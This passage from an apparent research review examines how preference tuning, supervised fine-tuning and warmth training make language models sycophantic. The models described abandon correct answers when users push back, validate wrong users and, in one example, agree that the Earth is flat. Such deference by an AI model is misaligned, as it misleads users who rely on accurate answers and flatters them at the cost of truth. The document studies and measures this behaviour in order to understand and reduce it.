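To find the cause, Blank and colleagues repeated the DPO stage from the SFT checkpoint with parts of the data. Training on the judged pairs alone gave a deference rate of 21.1%, about 9 points above the SFT checkpoint. Training on the delta-learning pairs alone gave 38.1%, about 26 points above the checkpoint and more than the full mixture gave. In the developers' own runs, the two kinds of pairs had raised scores almost equally. The comparison is rough because it combines runs from two different SFT checkpoints, but the gap in deference is large.

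The mathematics of DPO suggests why the choice of teachers matters so much. Suppose that model C writes every chosen answer and model R every rejected one. Someone then sees two answers to the same prompt, y and y′, and has to guess which came from C. By Bayes' rule, the probability that C wrote y is

$$\frac{p_C(y)\,p_R(y')}{p_C(y)\,p_R(y') + p_C(y')\,p_R(y)} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}, \qquad r(y) = \ln\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

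Here p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities that each teacher assigns to answer y. The right-hand side is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the logarithm of the teachers' probability ratio as the reward. Any answer that C writes more often than R does gets a positive reward, whatever its quality. If C defers to users more often than R does, the implied reward for deferring is roughly the logarithm of the ratio of their deference rates.

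Blank and colleagues tested this prediction on 15 new students. They took nine teachers from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families, paired them within each family, and regenerated the answers to the delta-learning prompts. The log-ratio of the two teachers' deference rates accounted for 76% of the variance in the students' deference. In the original pair, Qwen3-32B deferred 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. The student trained on that pair had a deference rate of 35% according to the paper's text, or 38.1% according to its full results. When the researchers swapped the labels to make the small model's answers the chosen ones, the student's rate was 0.6%.

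They also ran the full MMLU test on all 49 models and checkpoints, so accuracy and deference were measured for the same students. The table shows some of the runs that started from Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint. The chosen teacher is listed first in each pair.

| Further training | Deference | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 12.5% | 56.3% |
| DPO, full Olmo 3 data | 31.6% | 57.5% |
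| DPO, judged pairs only | 21.1% | 57.2% |
| DPO, Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 38.1% | 57.7% |
| DPO, Qwen3-0.6B over Qwen3-32B | 0.6% | 39.3% |
| DPO, Qwen3-14B over Qwen3-4B | 24.5% | 57.5% |
| DPO, Qwen3-4B over Qwen3-14B | 6.6% | 53.7% |
| DPO, OLMo 2 32B over OLMo 2 7B | 11.9% | 57.6% |
| DPO, OLMo 2 7B over OLMo 2 32B | 17.9% | 55.2% |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 21.3% | 58.0% |

The OLMo 2 runs are the most encouraging for developers. Training the student to prefer the larger model's answers left its deference about where it started, and its accuracy ended as high as in the other successful DPO runs. In this family, the larger model is less deferential than the smaller one, giving way 27.1% of the time compared with 46.4%. A strong teacher that is also relatively firm may therefore improve a student's accuracy without making it more deferential.

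The two runs with Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B don't fit the theory. The 14B model gave way slightly less often than the 4B model (5.3% against 6.7%), so preferring its answers should have reduced the student's deference a little. Instead, deference nearly doubled, and it fell by almost half when the labels were reversed. In these runs, the student's deference tracked the teachers' capability rather than their deference. The teachers' deference probably matters, given the overall correlation, but some other difference between stronger and weaker models seems to matter too.

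Reversing the labels shows how much the direction of the pairs matters, but it does not solve the problem. The student that learned to prefer Qwen3-0.6B scored only 39.3% on MMLU. Part of the drop comes from wordy answers, which hit the test's 16-token limit before giving a letter on 21% of questions. Even among answers with a readable letter, accuracy was about 50%. This student also gave way 81.7% of the time when the user named a wrong option. Qwen3-0.6B has a similar pattern, giving way to 0.6% of vague challenges and 59.1% of specific ones. A model that repeats its last answer unless it sees a different letter would behave this way, so the low rate on vague challenges may have little to do with good judgement.

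The accuracy gains in the table are small, and formatting explains much of the official model's gain. After SFT, 1.9% of its answers had no readable letter and counted as wrong, compared with 0.3% after DPO. Among readable answers, accuracy rose only from about 57.4% to 57.7%. The main evidence that scores rose along with deference in Olmo 3 is therefore the much larger gains in mathematics and reasoning that Ettinger and colleagues report for the same released checkpoints. For the retrained students, MMLU is the only task score Blank and colleagues report, so it is unclear how much mathematical ability each pair of teachers added.

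### Other training objectives

Methods other than DPO also have this effect. Blank and colleagues trained the SFT checkpoint on Olmo 3's preference data with six other objectives that use both good and bad answers: KTO, IPO, ORPO, SimPO and two versions of APO. Deference ended between 32% and 45%, at or above the level after DPO. Some of the resulting models were partly broken, and one trained with APO gave no readable second answer in almost half of the conversations. But the ORPO model nearly always gave a readable answer, and it deferred 44.1% of the time while its MMLU accuracy stayed at 56.3%, so deference can evidently rise without any gain in accuracy on that test.

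Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone raised deference to 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's, and gave an MMLU accuracy of 58.0%. Imitation therefore explains some of the effect, and the contrast with the rejected answers adds more. As with the bold headings, this contrast can make a student exceed its teachers. Qwen3-32B gave way to only 13.6% of the vague challenges, while the student trained to prefer Qwen3-32B's answers to Qwen3-0.6B's gave way to 38.1%.

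### Why the preference data looked harmless

The chosen answers did not agree with users more than the rejected ones did. Blank and colleagues found this by having Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, score how strongly both answers in every pair endorsed the user's stance, without labels showing which was chosen.

Training on this dataset made the model more deferential, even though the preference labels favored agreeing with users who were right and not with users who were wrong. In 3,761 pairs, the user believed something false and exactly one answer endorsed that belief. The endorsing answer was the chosen one in only 10.6% of these pairs, compared with 87.3% of the equivalent pairs in which the user's belief was true.

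The dataset also contained almost no examples that resembled the test. Only 4% had more than one turn, and the researchers found just 11 in which the user corrected a fact. In those, the user was usually asking for an update that the model had missed, and both answers complied.

Removing the training pairs suspected of causing deference did not reduce it, even when the researchers removed as many as 60,000. To find these pairs, they computed how the model's internal activations on the test questions had changed between SFT and DPO, then scored each pair by how closely the difference between its chosen and rejected answers matched that change. In earlier work, removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs had eliminated 63% of another unwanted behavior. The researchers also tried to find the most harmful pairs by selecting those that best matched an instruction to yield to social pressure. Student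 models trained on 25,000 of these gave way at most three points more often than those trained on random pairs.

Deference rose with the total amount of data. With random samples of the delta-learning pairs, it was 14.3% after 10,000 pairs, 27.3% after 50,000 and 33.0% after 100,000. About 75,000 pairs were enough to match the deference of the official DPO checkpoint, so a developer could randomly delete more than 70% of the full dataset without reducing it.

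Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread thinly over the whole dataset. Two teachers differ in many small habits of wording, and training towards one and away from the other may also shift the student on traits that seldom appear in any single answer. Researchers have observed similar transfers in *subliminal learning*, where a model picks up another model's trait from data that seem unrelated to it. If the signal is spread this way, a developer who reads the pairs one at a time will not find the problem.

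Another, simpler possibility is that the student learns from ordinary requests to respond more closely to what the user has just written. Stronger models do this better than small ones, which often miss or ignore part of a message. The student could then obey when told "Correct yourself immediately". This would fit the odd result with Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B, and would explain how a model could learn to correct false beliefs and still change its answer when the user demands it. However, Olmo 3's score for following precise instructions hardly changed at the DPO stage, and Blank and colleagues did not test this explanation. A test could include challenges to wrong answers, where obeying the user could improve the result.

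Whatever the cause, the scores don't seem to depend on the deference. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reproduced both the rise in Olmo 3 and the weak effect of filtering. They then penalized training for relying on an internal representation of sycophancy, which preserved DPO's benchmark gains while keeping deference near the SFT level.

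### Tülu 3 improved without becoming more deferential

Tülu 3 went through the same three stages, but its deference fell. Blank and colleagues measured it at 11.4% after SFT, 7.0% after DPO and 5.3% after RLVR. When the user named a wrong option, the rate fell from 71.4% to 61.2% after DPO, then rose to 65.7% after RLVR.

The DPO stage still raised scores by about as much as delta learning did. In the run that Geng and colleagues used for comparison, the average rose from 57.2 to 63.0, MATH from 31.2 to 42.6 and TruthfulQA from 46.8 to 56.1. An independent team, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), repeated the training in *When Data Is the Algorithm*. They applied Tülu 3's preference data to a Llama model after SFT, and its average over 14 tests rose from 50.1 to 54.0. MATH rose from 12.1 to 22.7 under their test conditions, and a Qwen model improved by a similar amount overall. They didn't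 measure deference, but their results make it unlikely that Tülu 3's gains were a chance result of one run.

Tülu 3's preference pairs all came from a pool of models, with GPT-4o as the judge, rather than from a fixed pair of teachers. To test whether the source of the pairs affected deference, Blank and colleagues kept Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint and prompts but had Qwen3-32B write every chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one. Deference to vague challenges rose to 27.0%, compared with 7.0% for the official DPO model, and MMLU accuracy was 58.5%, compared with 57.5%. The starting model and prompts can't explain the difference in deference, since they were the same for both models.

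This comparison depends on how the user objects. When the user named a wrong option, the retrained Tülu model gave way 59.7% of the time, slightly less than the official DPO model and well below the SFT checkpoint. Delta learning seems to have made the model more likely to give way to vague objections but no more likely to accept a specific wrong answer. A developer who tested only objections that named a wrong option would have concluded that the new data reduced deference.

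### Doubts about the gains from delta learning

Later work suggests that delta learning may improve scores less than it first appeared to. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) took the prompts from a preference dataset for OLMo 2 and regenerated the answers with several fixed pairs of teachers. The original data, which used judged answers from many models, raised the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's scores on four tests by an average of 4.80 points, while the data from fixed pairs lowered them by an average of 0.14 points. The judged data also did better for six other student models.

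They attribute the difference to habits that identify the teacher. Suppose that a formatting feature appears in a share p_C of the chosen teacher's answers and p_R of the rejected teacher's. If the two teachers write independently, someone who looks only at this feature can pick out the chosen answer with accuracy

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_C - p_R\rvert$$

If the teacher that writes the chosen answers uses bullet points in 80% of them, and the teacher that writes the rejected answers uses them in 30%, bullet points alone identify the chosen answer 75% of the time. More data from the same two teachers doesn't make this clue less reliable, but a varied pool of teachers does, because the teacher that uses more bullet points then sometimes writes the rejected answer.

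Curci and colleagues found such shortcuts. When Qwen3-4B was paired with Qwen3-0.6B, the chosen answer was longer 82% of the time. For two pairs of teachers on mathematics problems, a classifier given only formatting, not length, separated chosen from rejected answers with scores of 0.83 and 1.00, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. During training, students became much better at distinguishing chosen from rejected answers in the fixed-pair data than in the judged data, but their test scores hardly improved. Drawing answers from nine models without a judge helped three of four students, but they gained less than with the judged data.

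These results conflict with the Olmo 3 developers' comparison and with Geng and colleagues' finding that a fixed pair matched judged data for both Tülu 3 and a larger OLMo 2 model. The studies used different students, prompts and teachers, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. Many students in the more recent study were small or older models, which may have picked up a distant teacher's formatting more easily than its reasoning.

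If the more pessimistic results hold more widely, a fixed pair of teachers could make a model more deferential without making it more capable. By the same reasoning, varying the teachers and judging each answer should weaken the clues unrelated to quality. This fits the smaller rise from Olmo 3's judged pairs and the fall in Tülu 3, but Curci and colleagues did not measure deference. A direct test would be to train the same student on fixed and mixed teachers, then report mathematics scores and both kinds of answer change for each run.

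## Audits of which training stage adds the deference

Olmo 3 became more deferential at its DPO stage, but other models might already defer after pre-training or supervised fine-tuning, with preference tuning only adjusting how much. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about which stage adds the deference, and audits published between July and November 2026 still trace it to different stages.

### The early dispute over RLHF

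In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues tested whether models repeat a user's opinions. In each item, the user gives a short biography that reveals a view on politics, philosophy or AI research, then asks a question with two possible answers, one of which matches that view. Large models strongly favored the matching answer.

The plot that many readers cited as evidence that RLHF causes sycophancy shows agreement rising with model size and changing little with the number of RLHF steps. Large models already agreed with users before any RLHF, and at 22 billion parameters agreement fell slightly as RLHF continued. A model trained only to predict text might well agree with users, because a passage that expresses an opinion often continues with more text that supports it.

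OpenAI's models behaved differently. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, recount that in 2023 a pseudonymous researcher, nostalgebraist, reran the questions about AI research on them. OpenAI's base models barely favored the user's view at any size. One of the largest, davinci, sided with the user 53.7% of the time, where 50% is neutral. Only the later, instruction-tuned models clearly favored the user's view. Also in 2023, Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in Google's larger PaLM base models, and instruction tuning increased it.

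Outsiders could not work out why these results differed because they lacked the companies' training data and intermediate checkpoints. The RLHF explanation remained popular, partly because Anthropic's 2023 paper on sycophancy had shown that raters sometimes prefer a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

### Three model families, checkpoint by checkpoint

Yang and colleagues tested the explanation on three model families with public checkpoints: Olmo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 3B. Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base model. Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 both finish training with RLVR. SmolLM3's preference stage uses APO, a method related to DPO, and its final version is a weighted average of the preference-tuned model and one trained on long documents.

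The researchers ran three tests on every checkpoint. For SycEval, they drew 500 grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 500 medical questions from MedQuAD. They challenged each correct answer with eight of the benchmark's escalating rebuttals, each naming a wrong answer. Half of the rebuttals followed the model's answer, and the other half came before the question in a new conversation. The score is the regressive rate over all challenges.

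The second test reuses the opinion questions from Perez and colleagues. Its score is the share of clear answers that side with the user. The third, ELEPHANT, consists mostly of requests for personal advice. A model judge checks whether the reply validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing of the problem.

| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference tuning | Final |
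|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval (regressive rate) | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | Olmo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | Olmo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT (advice) | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | Olmo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
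| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In every row, the SFT checkpoint scores at least 92% as high as the preference-tuned model and at least 85% as high as the final model. Preference tuning raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that pre-training and SFT establish most of the sycophancy and that preference tuning plays a secondary role.

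Preference tuning raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons. Three of those increases were in Olmo 3, which became slightly more sycophantic on all three tests. The fourth was Tülu 3's rise of 7.2 points on opinions. The score stayed level or fell in the other five comparisons, so preference tuning doesn't reliably make models more sycophantic.

### Problems with the percentages

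The 92% and 85% figures measure sycophancy from zero, but the opinion test should be measured from 50%, because a model that ignored the user's biography would still match the user's view about half the time. Olmo 3's excess over 50% is 29.6 points after SFT and 43.5 points at the end, so the SFT model has 68% of the final excess, not 85%. Tülu 3's SFT model has 83% of the preference-tuned model's excess, not 92%. Later training therefore matters more than the published percentages suggest, though the SFT checkpoints still have most of the final excess, and about half of it was already present in the base models.

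RLVR accounts for most of Olmo 3's later increase on opinions, adding 11.7 points, compared with 8.0 for SFT and 2.2 for DPO. On political questions, agreement rose from 75.2% to 93.0%. The judge discards neutral answers, but this can't explain the jump because the number of answers with a clear stance varied only slightly between checkpoints. Tülu 3's RLVR stage added only 1.5 points.

This is surprising, because a reward for correct answers gives a model no obvious reason to adopt a user's politics. Yang and colleagues couldn't look for the cause in the data because Olmo 3's developers released the prompts and rewards for this stage but not the answers. RLVR also raised the regressive rate on mathematics from 53.5% to 60.6%. Blank and colleagues, however, had found almost no change in deference at the same stage when they used objections that named no answer. Developers can't assume that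 checkable rewards have no effect on how accommodating a model is.

The base models' SycEval scores are hard to interpret. Base models have no chat format, so the researchers gave them a transcript in which the words "Revised Answer:" follow the user's rebuttal. A text predictor should produce a different answer after those words, so the high base scores may reflect the format more than any tendency to defer to users. The base scores on ELEPHANT are also hard to interpret because they exclude incoherent replies. Only 15–36% of Olmo 3's base replies passed this filter, depending on the dataset.

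The averages also hide changes in opposite directions. At Olmo 3's DPO stage, the regressive rate rose by 6.6 points on mathematics and fell by 4.5 points on medicine, for the combined rise of 3.3 points shown in the table. On ELEPHANT, Yang and colleagues looked separately at posts whose writers Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. After DPO, Olmo 3 validated these writers 13.6 points more often and was indirect 18.1 points more often, but it accepted their framing 17.2 points less often. Of these three changes, only the increase in validation counts toward the average in the table.

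The regressive rate also doesn't measure how models respond to users who are right. Yang and colleagues tested this by naming the correct answer after the model had given a wrong one. At Tülu 3's DPO stage, the progressive rate rose from 70.0% to 78.5% while the regressive rate fell, so the model became better at telling good corrections from bad ones. On mathematics alone, its progressive rate rose from 43.3% to 73.5%. Olmo 3 got worse on both measures, with its progressive rate falling from 76.4% to 71.2%. These comparisons are approximate because each checkpoint gets different questions wrong at first, but they are evidence against the idea that Olmo 3's DPO stage made the model more open to corrections of every kind.

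### Looking for the cause in the training data

To find out which data might teach sycophancy, Yang and colleagues recorded each model's activations on the agreeing and disagreeing answers to 450 of the opinion questions. The average difference between the two defines a direction in activation space. They then ran samples from each training dataset through the final model and measured how far the activations pointed in that direction, setting the average for all the training data to zero.

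SFT and preference data scored about the same. Their mean scores were, respectively, 0.025 and 0.025 in SmolLM3, 0.052 and 0.066 in Olmo 3, and 0.014 and 0.001 in Tülu 3. But the models see many more SFT examples. Counting each preference pair as one example, there are 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples in SmolLM3, 17 times as many in Olmo 3 and 7 times as many in Tülu 3. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all SFT datasets. Yang and colleagues infer that models get most of their exposure to sycophancy during SFT.

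This direction probably does not measure sycophancy in ordinary training data. Olmo 3's highest-scoring dataset consists of grade-school math problems about invented people, and the next consists of Python exercises. In a typical example, a farmer, Mr. Johnson, weighs his cows to check a news report, and the answer works through the arithmetic. The researchers note that high-scoring datasets tend to have named characters and cheerful words. They also found that pushing a model strongly along the direction made it answer "Agree" even when siding with the user meant answering "Disagree".

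They checked the direction by adding it to the models' activations while the models answered 20 prompts that invited flattery or false agreement. On a 100-point scale, this raised judged sycophancy by 26.5 points in SmolLM3 and 20.2 in Tülu 3, but by only 0.8 in Olmo 3, well within the margin of error. Subtracting the direction lowered Olmo 3's score by 11 points, so it has some connection to sycophancy there too. But the evidence for the direction is weakest in Olmo 3, the family in which preference tuning had the most consistent effect.

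The number of examples is also a poor guide to their influence. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, DPO raised Olmo 3's deference more than twice as much as training it to imitate the same chosen answers did. By Yang and colleagues' own measure, chosen answers also pointed further in the sycophancy direction than rejected ones in all three model families, though the average difference was small, at 0.020 to 0.025, and Olmo 3's median difference was zero.

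The larger problem for the paper's title, *Don't Blame The Preferences*, is that much of the SFT data came from other language models that had already been preference-tuned. A model that imitates their answers could pick up deference that preference tuning created in them. Even base models may be affected. Olmo 3's mid-training text, which the model sees before SFT, includes Tülu 3's SFT examples and reasoning written by Google's Gemini models.

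Yang and colleagues acknowledge the problem for SFT data. In a preliminary check, they found that replies people had written on Reddit scored lower than both the SFT and the preference data. However, human writing differs from model writing in many ways, so the check doesn't isolate what the models' answers contributed. A better experiment would repeat SFT with answers from people or from models that had not been preference-tuned, then compare the results. Without that comparison, the audit shows which stage raises the scores in three pipelines, but not whether human preferences are the original cause.

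### Two results for the same Olmo 3 checkpoints

Blank and colleagues found that DPO raised deference in Olmo 3 from 12.5% to 31.6%. Yang and colleagues report a rise from 60.5% to 63.8% for the same two checkpoints. Both studies measure how often a model abandons a correct answer, so the results seem to conflict.

The results differ partly because the papers express the change differently. Blank and colleagues say that deference more than doubled, while Yang and colleagues say that the SFT model has 95% of the DPO model's score. The comparable figure for Blank and colleagues' SFT model is 40% of the DPO model's rate. But a gap remains on any scale. DPO multiplied the odds of giving way by 3.2 in Blank and colleagues' study and by only 1.15 in Yang and colleagues' study.

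The type of pressure explains more. Blank and colleagues' main figures come from objections that named no alternative, whereas every rebuttal in Yang and colleagues' test named a wrong answer. The two studies look much more alike with the two kinds of objection side by side:

| Test | Olmo 3 after SFT | Olmo 3 after DPO | Tülu 3 after SFT | Tülu 3 after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues, no answer named | 12.5% | 31.6% | 11.4% | 7.0% |
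| Blank and colleagues, wrong answer named | 97.5% | 96.7% | 71.4% | 61.2% |
| Yang and colleagues, mathematics, wrong answer named | 46.9% | 53.5% | 27.6% | 23.0% |
| Yang and colleagues, medicine, wrong answer named | 86.7% | 82.2% | 79.6% | 69.9% |

Tülu 3 became less deferential at its DPO stage on all four measures. The disagreement is therefore confined to Olmo 3, where the only large increase came when users objected without naming an answer. When users named a wrong answer, the SFT model already gave in almost every time on Blank and colleagues' questions and most of the time on the medical ones, so DPO had little room to raise the rate. The SFT model gave in less often on mathematics, and there the rate rose after DPO.

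Most likely, Olmo 3 had already learned by the end of SFT to accept a specific answer from the user, and DPO taught it to back down even when the user offered none. This is an inference, because nobody has tried both kinds of objection on both sets of questions. An easy test would be to try Blank and colleagues' vague objections on the GSM8K problems.

Other differences may contribute. Blank and colleagues tested each checkpoint on the same, fairly easy questions and allowed only single-letter replies. Yang and colleagues challenged each checkpoint on the questions it got right and let it write a full answer. Half of their rebuttals also came before the question, when the model had not yet given an answer. If DPO mainly makes a model less likely to stick to its earlier answers, including these rebuttals would dilute the effect.

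SmolLM3 provides only weak evidence against the explanation that delta learning spreads deference. None of its scores rose at the preference stage, even though part of its preference data consists of answers from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the two models used for Olmo 3's delta-learning pairs. The evidence is weak because SmolLM3's Qwen3 pairs were for its reasoning mode, which Yang and colleagues switched off, and the rest of its preference data came from Tülu 3's preference mixture.

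### What base models do before tuning

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests five model families before and after tuning. The researchers added seven kinds of misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer, an irrelevant argument, examples with wrong labels, and a fake earlier answer from the assistant. They counted how often a model that was right without the cue switched to the answer the cue pointed to.

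Four of the five base models hardly ever switched. Llama 3.1's base model switched 11 times, while its finished version switched about 5,950 times. These counts may exaggerate the contrast, because a base model that gets fewer questions right has fewer opportunities to switch. Only Qwen2.5's base model switched more often than its finished version. This may be because its developers used instruction-tuned models to filter its pre-training data and write some of it, but Gupta and colleagues could not test this.

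They also studied how the models represent a cue internally. For each cue, they subtracted a model's average activations when it kept its answer from its average activations when it switched. In finished models, the resulting direction distinguished the two cases on datasets not used to construct it. Subtracting the direction from the activations corrected 7–20% of the errors caused by the cues, compared with under 5% for a random direction. Base models had only a weak version of this signal, which was clearest for the cue in which the user suggests an answer.

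Gupta and colleagues had intermediate checkpoints for OLMo 2, which changed most at SFT. Its switching rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT, and the directions were already close to those in the final model. This agrees with Yang and colleagues about the importance of SFT. Gupta and colleagues use "alignment tuning" in their title to mean all training between the base model and its release, not just preference tuning. They required models to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. In a small pilot that allowed reasoning, the direction was much weaker and largely different.

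Yao and colleagues found more deference in base models. They studied 13 checkpoints from five families and measured how far a claim shifts the model's probabilities, even when the answer stays the same. A model's *lead* is the log-odds of its own answer against the answer that the user claims. The *push* is the amount by which the claim reduces that lead. The model can switch to the claimed answer only if

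$$\text{push} \ge \text{lead}$$

A finished model that is more confident in its answers could therefore switch answers less often than its base model while giving the user's claim just as much weight. It would then look more resistant in an audit that counts only switches.

With this measure, every base model responded to claims in the prompt. A claim attributed to a professor moved the models more than a claim from an unreliable source did. This seems to contradict Gupta and colleagues, who gave base models the same prompts as finished models. Yao and colleagues instead used plain text ending in "Answer:". Base models are sensitive to format, so the different prompts may account for much of the disagreement.

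In Yao and colleagues' tests, the base models mostly kept their answers when the user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every tuned checkpoint abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did, even on questions where the two had similar leads. When the user named an alternative, most tuned models gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. This looks more like obedience than a reassessment of the evidence, and it fits the finding that Olmo 3 almost always switched to the answer the user named after SFT.

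The largest audit, Huang and Cai's *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), followed 741 checkpoints from 30 training runs and traced the deference to an earlier stage. Huang and Cai showed each model a short moral story with a verdict already written in the assistant's name, then had the user disagree. They measured how often the model changed the verdict, minus how often it did so after a neutral remark. This correction matters because Olmo 3 7B, at the end of its first pre-training stage, changed 46% of verdicts after a neutral remark. Blank and colleagues and Yang and colleagues report rates without such a correction.

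In most of these runs, models already gave way before post-training. For Olmo 3, the increase in how often the model changed its answer when shown an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, when data containing instructions entered the mix. Post-training then lowered this increase somewhat in the Instruct model and raised it in Olmo 3 Think. Apertus, another open model, gave way little until supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Across all the runs, the measure typically changed by 11 points, up or down, from base to finished model.

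These results don't directly contradict Yao and colleagues, who found that base models mostly held firm under a bare objection. Huang and Cai supplied the first verdict themselves and tested every story with each of the two possible verdicts, so a model that changes the verdict may be correcting a wrong one or abandoning a right one. Models may also be more likely to drop a verdict they didn't produce.

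Huang and Cai also examined which stories a model gives way on, and preference tuning mattered much more for this. They measured how well an earlier checkpoint's pattern of giving way predicts the finished model's, beyond what behavior without pressure already predicts. A score of 0 means the checkpoint doesn't help the prediction, and 1 means a perfect match. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the SFT checkpoint scored 0.53 and the DPO checkpoint 0.92. An average can therefore stay almost level through preference tuning while the model starts giving way on different questions. This happened with Olmo 3, whose regressive rate rose on mathematics and fell on medicine.

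## Training experiments that reward approval, warmth or support

Researchers can compare checkpoints to find the stage at which deference rises, but each stage usually changes several things at once. They can also look for causes by training a model towards one quality that developers or users want, such as warmth, and measuring what else changes. In most of these experiments, accommodation or approval rose while task scores stayed level, fell or were not measured. None reproduced the pattern in Olmo 3, where scores and deference rose together.

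### Models trained to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and used GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies more warmly, with empathy, informal wording and validating language, while keeping the facts the same. To imitate these rewritten replies, they retrained five models from 2024: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o.

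The experiment used supervised fine-tuning rather than preference tuning, with no comparisons between answers and no reward. It therefore can't show that preference tuning makes a model warmer or more deferential, but it can show whether training for warmth also affects accuracy. If it lowers accuracy, raters who reward a friendly tone could make a model less accurate even if they never choose a false answer over a true one.

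The main tests were 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA and MedQA (medicine), plus 125 prompts about conspiracy theories. Models answered in free text. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on the conspiracy prompts and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.4 points, and the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes particular models and conditions, because the average increase on each test was below 10.

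The researchers then added to each question a sentence in which the user expressed a feeling, described a relationship with the model or said how much was at stake. In some versions, the user also suggested a wrong answer. In an example from Ibrahim and colleagues, a user who is feeling down about everything says they think the Earth is flat. The original model politely explains that it is a sphere, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees that it is flat.

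| What the user adds to the question | Extra errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A false belief | 11 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

Only some of the 11 points are sycophancy. A model that had become worse at answering questions would also make more mistakes when the user suggested a wrong answer. In the comparison that includes false beliefs, the warm models already made 6.8 points more errors on plain questions, which leaves only about 4 points of extra deference. Some of the errors on plain questions may also be accommodation, since TruthfulQA and the conspiracy prompts often invite a false answer, but this is less plausible for trivia and medicine.

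The warm models scored about as well as the originals on the standard benchmarks MMLU and GSM8K, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A developer who checked only these benchmarks would have missed the problem in four of the five models. Ibrahim and colleagues do not settle why the scores held up. One possible reason is the test format, since MMLU asks for a choice among fixed options and the researchers sampled answers to both benchmarks with less randomness than in the main tests.

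To check whether retraining itself was the cause, they also trained Qwen, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Depending on the model and condition, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so training on these conversations doesn't make a model much less accurate by itself. The warm replies were shorter, but that explains little of the result, since adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

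The rewriting is a weaker part of the design. The researchers compared only 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals, so GPT-4o may have softened corrections in some of the others, and the models could have learned to do the same. Their definition of warmth also includes validating language, which is close to agreement. However, models also became less accurate when they were instructed to be warm without any retraining. When the user stated a false belief, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama 70B, although the effect was generally weaker and less consistent than after fine-tuning. Those models were not trained on the rewritten replies, so mistakes in the rewriting can't be the whole explanation.

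*Stylized user preference alignment with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* (Breuch and Cardoso Ferreira, 2025) is a small student project from Stanford. It replaced the chosen answers in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with sycophantic rewrites and ran DPO on a model with half a billion parameters. The model began to fill its answers with praise. Its accuracy score, the share of the project's other models that it beat on standard tests, fell from 0.78 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.40. But DPO on the original dataset also lowered the score, to 0.56, and the two runs used different training settings. The project did not test whether the model gave way to mistaken users. It mainly suggests that crude flattery in the training data can damage a very small model, which is a different problem from a capable model becoming more deferential.

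### Rubrics that reward support

Rubrics that a model uses to grade answers can unintentionally reward agreement when they emphasize a pleasant quality. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy, courtesy and social harmony. For each value, they had Claude Opus write one rubric that emphasized it and another that suppressed it by prioritizing its opposite. They didn't mention sycophancy when requesting the emphasized rubrics, but the one for social harmony favors answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The suppressed version rewards factual corrections even when they cause friction.

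The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B for 1,000 steps with each of the 40 rubrics and with a neutral one. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and learns from how each answer's score compares with the group's average. For each prompt, a larger model gave each of eight answers a score from 1 to 5. After training, they measured inappropriate agreement on about 3,300 new prompts, using a grader that accounts for whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

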